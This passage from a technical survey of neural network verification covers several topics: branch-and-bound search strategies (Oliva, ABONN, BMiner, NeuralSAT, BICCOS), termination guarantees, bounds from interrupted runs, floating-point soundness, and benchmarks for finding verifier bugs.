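*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ABONN, a verifier that predates Oliva and also uses the likelihood of finding counterexamples to guide its search. ABONN explores the tree in the style of *Monte Carlo tree search*, dividing its effort between branches that look promising and branches it has rarely visited. The paper reports tests on 552 queries.

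The Oliva paper compares the annealed variant with ABONN on 34 queries that have counterexamples. On those that took more than 300 seconds, Oliva was often faster, and it solved several that ABONN did not. In one case ABONN found no counterexample even after running past the 1,000-second limit.

However, Oliva was run several times with different random choices, while ABONN, which follows a fixed policy, was run once. Some of Oliva's advantage may therefore come from the extra computing time. Repeated runs are still a reasonable way to use several processors, since a query is settled as soon as one run finds a counterexample.

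### Skipping subproblems along a branch

BMiner, a verifier that Ren and colleagues presented in July 2026, also saves time on proofs. It uses the fact that lower bounds usually rise along a branch. Ren and colleagues call the point where the bounds turn positive the *verdict boundary*. An ordinary search computes a bound for every subproblem before that point, while BMiner skips some of these subproblems by fixing several ReLUs at once.

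Suppose the first positive bound is at depth 12. An ordinary search computes 13 bounds, including the root's. BMiner's exponential version computes nine, first at depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then at depths 12, 10 and 11 to narrow the range.

The second version extrapolates to the depth where the bound should reach zero. If the bound is −2 at the root and −1.5 at depth 4, it has risen by 0.125 per split, so the estimate is depth 16. If the bound at depth 16 is 0.4, the next estimate is depth 14.

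To keep the proof complete, BMiner must also examine the side branches. A jump over k splits leaves k side branches, one for the opposite phase of each split ReLU. The method therefore skips only inner nodes and must still prune every leaf. A binary tree with n leaves has n − 1 inner nodes, so skipping can save at most about half of the bound computations if the tree stays the same.

The measured savings are consistent with this limit. Compared with α,β-CROWN, the extrapolating version cut the average time by 17 to 29%, depending on the network, and by 44.7% in the best case. In the worst case it took 16.7% longer because it overshot the boundary and had to go back. The exponential version saved only about 4% on average.

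Bounds can fall along a branch because α,β-CROWN optimises its slopes separately for each subproblem. On four of the five networks, bounds never fell along at least 97% of branches, but on the four-layer MNIST network the share was 72%. A falling bound can slow BMiner but can't invalidate a proof.

### When a result holds in other branches

Suppose a verifier prunes a subproblem in which ReLUs 1 and 3 are both inactive. If the proof used only the query's input box and these two phases, then no counterexample makes both ReLUs inactive, and this result holds everywhere in the tree. If the proof also depended on a split of ReLU 7, even indirectly through an intermediate bound, the result must include that split as a condition.

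The result also depends on the property. Some inputs may well make both ReLUs inactive, and they could violate a different property. The result carries over to every property on the same box only if the subproblem's phases contradict each other, leaving it empty.

Such a result is often useless in the tree where it was found. The verifier reached the pruned subproblem by splitting on ReLU 1 and then, in the inactive half, on ReLU 3. Every other subproblem below these splits has ReLU 1 or ReLU 3 active, so the result excludes nothing new. Zhou, Brix and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to reusing pruned subproblems. For the result to be useful, the verifier must either reduce the number of phases it involves or apply it in a different tree.

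### NeuralSAT: clauses and restarts

NeuralSAT records the phases responsible for a failure as a *conflict clause*, as Planet does, but it computes bounds with the linear bound propagation library behind α,β-CROWN, along with an LP solver.

Duong and colleagues illustrate a run on the network

p = max(0, −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1), q = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), y = −p + q − 1,

with x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2. The property is y ≤ 0. At the root, the upper bound on y is 1. NeuralSAT first makes q inactive, which lowers the bound to −1 and proves the property for that branch. The learned clause is simply "q is active".

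With q active, x1 + x2 must be at least 1, so x2 cannot be negative. The pre-activation of p is then at least 0.5, and NeuralSAT fixes p as active without a split. Now y equals 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5, so the property holds. In this example the clause only makes the solver explore the other half of the split, as ordinary branch-and-bound would.

Longer chains of reasoning can give more useful clauses. Suppose the solver already has these facts about possible counterexamples:

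- If ReLU 1 is active, so is ReLU 2.
- If ReLU 2 is active, so is ReLU 4.
- If ReLU 1 is active and ReLU 5 is inactive, ReLU 3 is active.
- ReLUs 3 and 4 are not both active.

The solver makes ReLU 5 inactive in its third decision and ReLU 1 active in its sixth. The first three facts then make ReLUs 3 and 4 both active, which contradicts the last. Working backwards from the contradiction, the solver learns that ReLU 1 must be inactive or ReLU 5 active. The fourth and fifth decisions did not contribute to the contradiction, so the solver returns to the third decision and fixes ReLU 1 as inactive. Plain depth-first search would keep the fourth and fifth decisions and could reach the same contradiction again when it tries their alternatives.

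NeuralSAT also restarts after 300 subproblems or 50 seconds. It discards its splits but keeps its clauses, then splits in a different order, so the old clauses can prune branches of the new tree.

On 60 hard queries about image classifiers, NeuralSAT proved 38 properties without restarts and 58 with them. All 60 properties hold, so the gain did not come from finding counterexamples sooner. Both versions learned clauses, and a restart also changes the splits, so the comparison does not show how much clause learning contributed. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would do little without learned clauses, but they did not test a version with clause learning switched off. α,β-CROWN, which did not learn clauses at the time, proved all 60.

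They also point out that on their largest network, with 62,464 ReLUs, an average clause of 16 phases rules out 2^62,448 phase combinations. That is only one in 65,536 of all combinations, and many of these may never occur on any input.

### BICCOS: cutting planes from pruned subproblems

A conflict clause has no effect on a branch until the solver has fixed all but one of the clause's phases. BICCOS makes conflicts useful earlier by turning them into cutting planes.

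BICCOS uses the variables δ from the MILP encoding, where 1 means active and 0 means inactive. If a pruned subproblem has ReLUs 1 and 3 inactive, the cut is

δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1.

In general, with m ReLUs active in the pruned subproblem,

(sum of δ over its active ReLUs) − (sum of δ over its inactive ReLUs) ≤ m − 1.

When every δ is 0 or 1, this constraint excludes only the combination of phases in the pruned subproblem. In the relaxation, where δ can take any value between 0 and 1, it can exclude much more.

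For example, suppose ReLUs 1 and 3 both have pre-activations of 0, with bounds of −1 and 3. The triangle relaxation lets each output reach 0.75, with δ = ¼, so the two outputs can add up to 1.5. These values of δ violate the cut, which lowers the maximum sum to 1 even though the verifier hasn't split on either ReLU.

BICCOS tries to shorten a cut by dropping splits that the proof may not have needed. It keeps every split whose multiplier is positive in the bound calculation. Among the others, it drops those that raised the lower bound least when the verifier made them. It then recomputes the bound without them. If the new bound still proves the property, the remaining splits give a stronger cut.

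BICCOS can also combine cuts. If one cut rules out ReLUs 1 and 2 both being active, and another rules out ReLU 1 being active while ReLU 2 is inactive, then ReLU 1 must be inactive in any counterexample.

Search order also matters for proofs. Zhou, Brix and colleagues switch from depth-first to breadth-first search because subproblems near the root have few fixed phases, so the cutting planes derived from them have few terms.

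Before the main search, BICCOS can also grow several shallow trees with different splits and share all cuts among them. Here it expands the subproblems with the highest lower bounds first, the opposite of Oliva's order, because these are closest to a proof and each proof can supply a cut. BICCOS then keeps the tree it has expanded most often.

The next table shows the share of properties proved as the developers added these components. The last column gives the share for which attacks found no counterexample.

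| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With shortened cuts | With several trees as well | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | 62.5% | 61.5% | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 78.5% |
| oval22 | 66.7% | 73.3% | 70.0% | 90.0% |

The shortened cuts helped on every benchmark in the table, and on the MNIST network they resolved every property that attacks had not disproved. The extra trees made little difference and sometimes reduced the number of proofs. On oval22, a version that could also use cuts from a MILP solver proved 86.7%, so the two sources of cuts seem to complement each other.

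On CNN-B-Adv, the average number of subproblems fell from 18,106 to 9,804 with the shortened cuts. On another CIFAR-10 network, CNN-A-Mix-4, it rose from 1,566 to 26,609. Each average covers only the properties proved by that version of the verifier. The cuts raised the share of properties proved from 51% to 55%, so a few hard new proofs may explain much of the increase.

### Whether this is still plain branch-and-bound

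Oliva and ABONN fit the generic loop without changes, because they affect only which subproblem it picks next. BMiner fits if we count a jump over k splits as one split into k + 1 parts, which together cover the original subproblem.

NeuralSAT and BICCOS fit only a broader definition of branch-and-bound. Their proofs still divide the query into cases that cover every input, but whether the verifier can prune a subproblem no longer depends only on that subproblem's own splits and bound. BICCOS is well described as *branch-and-cut*, the integer programming term for a search that adds cutting planes as it runs. NeuralSAT is closer to a SAT solver that uses branch-and-bound's relaxations.

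Learned clauses and cuts make the subproblems depend on one another. In plain branch-and-bound, several machines can work on separate branches without communicating, and a proof checker can verify the leaves in any order. With learned clauses or cuts, the machines have to share them to get the full benefit, and the checker must verify each one before accepting any leaf that depends on it.

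## Termination, and what an unfinished run still proves

For ReLU splits, a short counting argument guarantees that the search ends with an answer. For input splits, the guarantee depends on the margin.

### Why ReLU splitting ends

Suppose a query has k unstable ReLUs at the root. Each ReLU split fixes one of them, so no branch has more than k splits. The tree therefore has at most 2^k leaves and 2^(k+1) − 1 subproblems in total.

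Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, the network computes a single linear function g·x + d. Each pre-activation z_j is also linear in the inputs, so the verifier can solve an LP:

minimise g·x + d over the box, with z_j ≥ 0 for each active ReLU and z_j ≤ 0 for each inactive one.

The result always settles the leaf:

- If the LP has no solution, the phases contradict each other and the leaf contains no inputs.
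- If the minimum is positive, the property holds on the leaf.
- If the minimum is zero or negative, the LP's solution is a real counterexample, because the network has exactly these phases on that input.

An input with z_j = 0 belongs to both halves of a split, which is harmless because the ReLU outputs 0 in either phase.

Most proofs need far fewer subproblems than this limit. In an example from Ugare and colleagues, verifying a network with four ReLUs could take up to 31 subproblems but takes nine. Reaching the limit is impractical on larger networks. β-CROWN averages about 2,250 branches per second on the Base network, which has 3,172 ReLUs. At that rate, a complete tree over 22 ReLUs would take about an hour, and one over 60 ReLUs would take over 30 million years. Wang and colleagues note that β-CROWN usually finishes or times out before it has split every unstable ReLU.

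### The leaf bound must use every sign constraint

The argument fails if the verifier replaces the LP with a bound that ignores the sign constraints. *Fast and Complete* proves this with the function

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x), for x between −1 and 1,

and the property f ≥ 0. The output is always 0, so the property holds. Splitting both ReLUs gives four leaves. Where the phases agree, plain linear bound propagation gives the correct bound of 0. Where they differ, f becomes x or −x. Only x = 0 fits these phases, but bound propagation minimises over the whole box and returns −1. No ReLU is left to split, so the verifier cannot finish the proof.

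The paper's second theorem states that the search is complete if an LP solver detects every empty leaf. Its proof reasons that bound propagation is exact on all other leaves because the network is linear there, but this does not follow. In the one-ReLU example used earlier to explain β-CROWN, both leaves contain inputs, yet plain bound propagation gives −0.25 instead of the true minimum of 0.25. The verifier itself avoids the problem because it also uses the LP solver, with the sign constraints included, to compute the lower bound.

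β-CROWN is complete without an LP solver. On a leaf with every phase fixed, no slopes remain to choose and the intermediate bounds no longer matter, so the best multipliers β give the same result as the LP, even on an empty leaf.

The proof requires the optimisation to converge, which the settings in the experiments do not guarantee. Wang and colleagues used 20 gradient steps and reduced the step size by 2% each time. Steps that shrink at this rate cover only a limited total distance, so β could stop short of its best value even with more steps. To guarantee convergence, they propose choosing the length of each step with a line search.

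### Input splitting needs a margin

The argument that input splitting terminates relies on bounds that tighten as the boxes shrink. Counting splits is not enough, because a verifier can always halve a box again.

Let w be the length of a box's longest side, and suppose that, for some constant C, the lower bound on every box is within Cw of the true minimum. If the property holds with margin m, the true minimum on every box is at least m. The lower bound is then at least m − Cw, which is positive once w is less than m/C. The verifier can prune every box that small, so the search ends.

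If the original box has width W in each of d dimensions, cutting it into boxes of width m/C gives about

(CW/m)^d

boxes. The table uses C = 2 and W = 1.

| Margin | Box width needed | Boxes with 2 inputs | Boxes with 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 10^10 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 400 | about 10^13 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10^20 |

Halving the margin multiplies the number of boxes by 4 with two inputs and by 1,024 with ten. This is the worst case, since the verifier can prune larger boxes wherever the output is well above zero.

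A similar argument covers false properties. If the lowest output is −m, the centre of some box also has a negative output once the boxes are small enough. However, the verifier must eventually process every open box. A depth-first search could keep halving boxes around a point where the output just touches zero and never reach a counterexample elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the error limit described in the section on ACAS Xu that ReluVal's input splitting always converges in a finite number of steps. They assume that the output interval is at most L times as wide as the input box, for some constant L, and that a box inside a larger one never gives an output interval extending beyond the larger box's. Both assumptions hold for interval arithmetic on any ReLU network with finitely many layers. The proof shows that a finite number of splits can bring the error below any chosen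 positive value, but not that the error ever becomes zero, so it guarantees an answer only when the margin is not zero.

With a zero margin, the search may never end. Consider

f(x) = max(0, 3x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 3x), for x between 0 and 1.

Here f(x) = |3x − 1|, so the property f > 0 fails only at x = 1/3. Repeated halving never places 1/3 at the end or centre of a box, so at every stage one box contains it in its interior. The verifier cannot prune that box, because interval arithmetic gives it a lower bound of 0. It also cannot report a counterexample, since the output at the box's centre is positive. ReLU splitting finishes within seven subproblems, because an LP on a leaf finds x = 1/3 exactly.

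Requiring only f ≥ 0 would settle this query, but it doesn't guarantee that input splitting terminates in general. For example, the function max(0, 3x − 1) − max(0, 3x − 1) is always 0, but both interval arithmetic and the triangle relaxation give a negative lower bound on any box with 1/3 in its interior. Input splitting with either bound would run forever, while ReLU splitting would still terminate.

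### Sigmoid networks have no last split

The counting argument for ReLUs extends to any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces. Huchette and colleagues list several, including hard tanh, which has three pieces. The branch-and-bound tree for a network with k hard tanh neurons has at most 3^k leaves.

A sigmoid stays curved no matter how finely the verifier divides its input range, so the search never reaches a leaf that an LP can solve exactly. The bounds still converge as the intervals shrink, so the verifier settles queries with a non-zero margin.

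It is less clear whether any algorithm can settle every query about these networks. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that this question, for a class of activation functions that includes sigmoid and tanh, is equivalent to a problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski that was still open at the time. *Verisig* (2018) shows that an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true. For networks with one hidden layer, it shows that an algorithm exists under mild assumptions about the weights alone.

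*Verisig* also argues that the problem is solvable for any number of layers if every constraint may be off by a small amount δ. This fits the margin argument, since only queries very close to the boundary between true and false are difficult.

### Bounds at every moment

An interrupted search can still bound the network's minimum output. If the smallest lower bound among the open subproblems is zero or negative, it is also a lower bound on the network's minimum, because the pruned subproblems all have positive lower bounds. The lowest output found so far, which the loop of Bunel and colleagues also stores, is an upper bound.

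The two-neuron network from the earlier sections, with the property y > −5, shows how these two bounds change. The verifier splits the inputs, uses interval arithmetic for lower bounds, and runs the network at the centre of each box. After two splits, the tree has five nodes.

| Box | Lower bound on y + 5 | y + 5 at the centre | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | −3 | 5 | split |
| x1 ≥ 0 | −1 | 4 | split |
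| x1 ≤ 0 | −1 | 4 | open |
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | 1 | 3 | pruned |
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 1 | 5 | pruned |

The true minimum of y + 5 is 1. At the root, the bounds on it are −3 and 5. The first split tightens them to −1 and 4, and the second to −1 and 3.

If time runs out here, the verifier cannot determine whether y > −5 holds everywhere. But it has proved that y never falls below −6, which may be enough for some purposes. It has also proved y > −5 on half of the input box, so any counterexample must have x1 ≤ 0.

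The second split proved the property on half the box but left the lower bound at −1. The share of the box already proved can therefore be a better measure of progress than the bound. It is easy to compute with input splits, since each bisection halves a box's volume. A ReLU split can divide the volume very unevenly or leave one side empty, so the number of pruned subproblems is a poor measure of how much of the box they cover.

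In some verifiers, lower bounds can fall after a split, so the range could also widen. A verifier can prevent this by giving each new subproblem a lower bound no smaller than its parent's.

### What a yes-or-no answer discards

Wang and colleagues also used β-CROWN as an incomplete verifier by stopping it early. They compared it with SDP-FO, which uses a semidefinite relaxation. Such relaxations can be tighter than linear ones but take much longer to compute. On one MNIST classifier, β-CROWN proved robustness for 70.5% of images. SDP-FO proved it for 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image, according to the SDP-FO paper.

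A solver that only checks whether a relaxation contains a possible counterexample never computes a numerical lower bound. If it times out, it can still list the subproblems it has ruled out, but it cannot bound how low the output might go in the others. ReluVal has an optional mode that reports smaller boxes on which the property holds and keeps splitting until each remaining box contains a known counterexample.

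The annual competition gives no credit for partial results. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a timeout scores zero points, the same as "unknown" or a crash.

A completed proof also guarantees a minimum margin, which is the smallest lower bound among the pruned leaves. In the two-neuron example, two more boxes complete the proof, and all four leaves have a lower bound of 1, so the property holds with a margin of at least 1. A tool that reports only "holds" discards this bound.

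The search tree can also speed up later proofs. Ugare and colleagues store the tree and its bounds, then reuse them after small changes to the network's weights. In their four-ReLU example, the verifier bounds nine subproblems for the original network. For the changed network, it starts from a shortened version of the stored tree and bounds only three. Reuse made verification 2.4 times faster on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for ACAS Xu.

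### From the theorem to the program

The completeness theorems assume unlimited time and memory. β-CROWN's published algorithm also stops when the list of open subproblems reaches a memory limit, or when the upper and lower bounds are close enough. Either condition can end the search without proving or disproving the property. In the 2025 competition, the time limits for a benchmark's queries could total at most six hours, which allows an average of 3.6 minutes each for 100 queries.

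The theorems also assume exact arithmetic, whereas most verifiers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. Rounding can push a computed lower bound above the true minimum, causing the verifier to prune a subproblem that contains a counterexample. ReluVal prevents this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Its developers also found that rounding errors had caused Reluplex to report some false counterexamples. PyRAT's developers say its bounds also account for floating-point error.

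Careful rounding in the verifier keeps a proof about the exact network valid, but the network in use also rounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that a correct bound on the exact output may not cover the output a computer produces. The order of additions alone can change a result. In double precision, computing 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, because 2^53 + 1 has too many digits to store. Subtracting first, then adding 1, gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

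The function |3x − 1| from above has the same problem. The double-precision number nearest to 1/3 is slightly less than 1/3, so the exact network outputs about 5.6 × 10^−17 there and satisfies f > 0. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds 3x to 1, so the computed output is 0 and violates the property. A processor that rounds only once, after multiplying and adding, gives the positive value instead. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is a recent paper on proofs for networks run in floating-point arithmetic.

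Programming errors can also make a proof wrong, and they are hard to detect when nobody knows the correct answer. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that every property in a set of vision transformer queries held, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later traced the result to problems with an external solver, so these answers were not valid proofs.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) test for such errors in *SoundnessBench* by training networks to have known counterexamples. For half of the images, they choose an input within the allowed region and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin. They also train the network to withstand attacks everywhere else, then discard any query on which a stronger attack finds a counterexample. A verifier's initial attack is therefore likely to fail, so the verifier has to attempt a proof. If it reports that the property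 holds for a query with a known counterexample, it has a bug.

The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. A known counterexample can also help developers find the error, because they can follow it down the search tree to the subproblem that the verifier wrongly pruned.

A verifier can pass the benchmark and still have bugs. Some verifiers produce a proof that a separate program can check, which guards against errors in individual answers. However, Zhou and colleagues point out that this approach cannot test most verifiers because it works only with specific ones.
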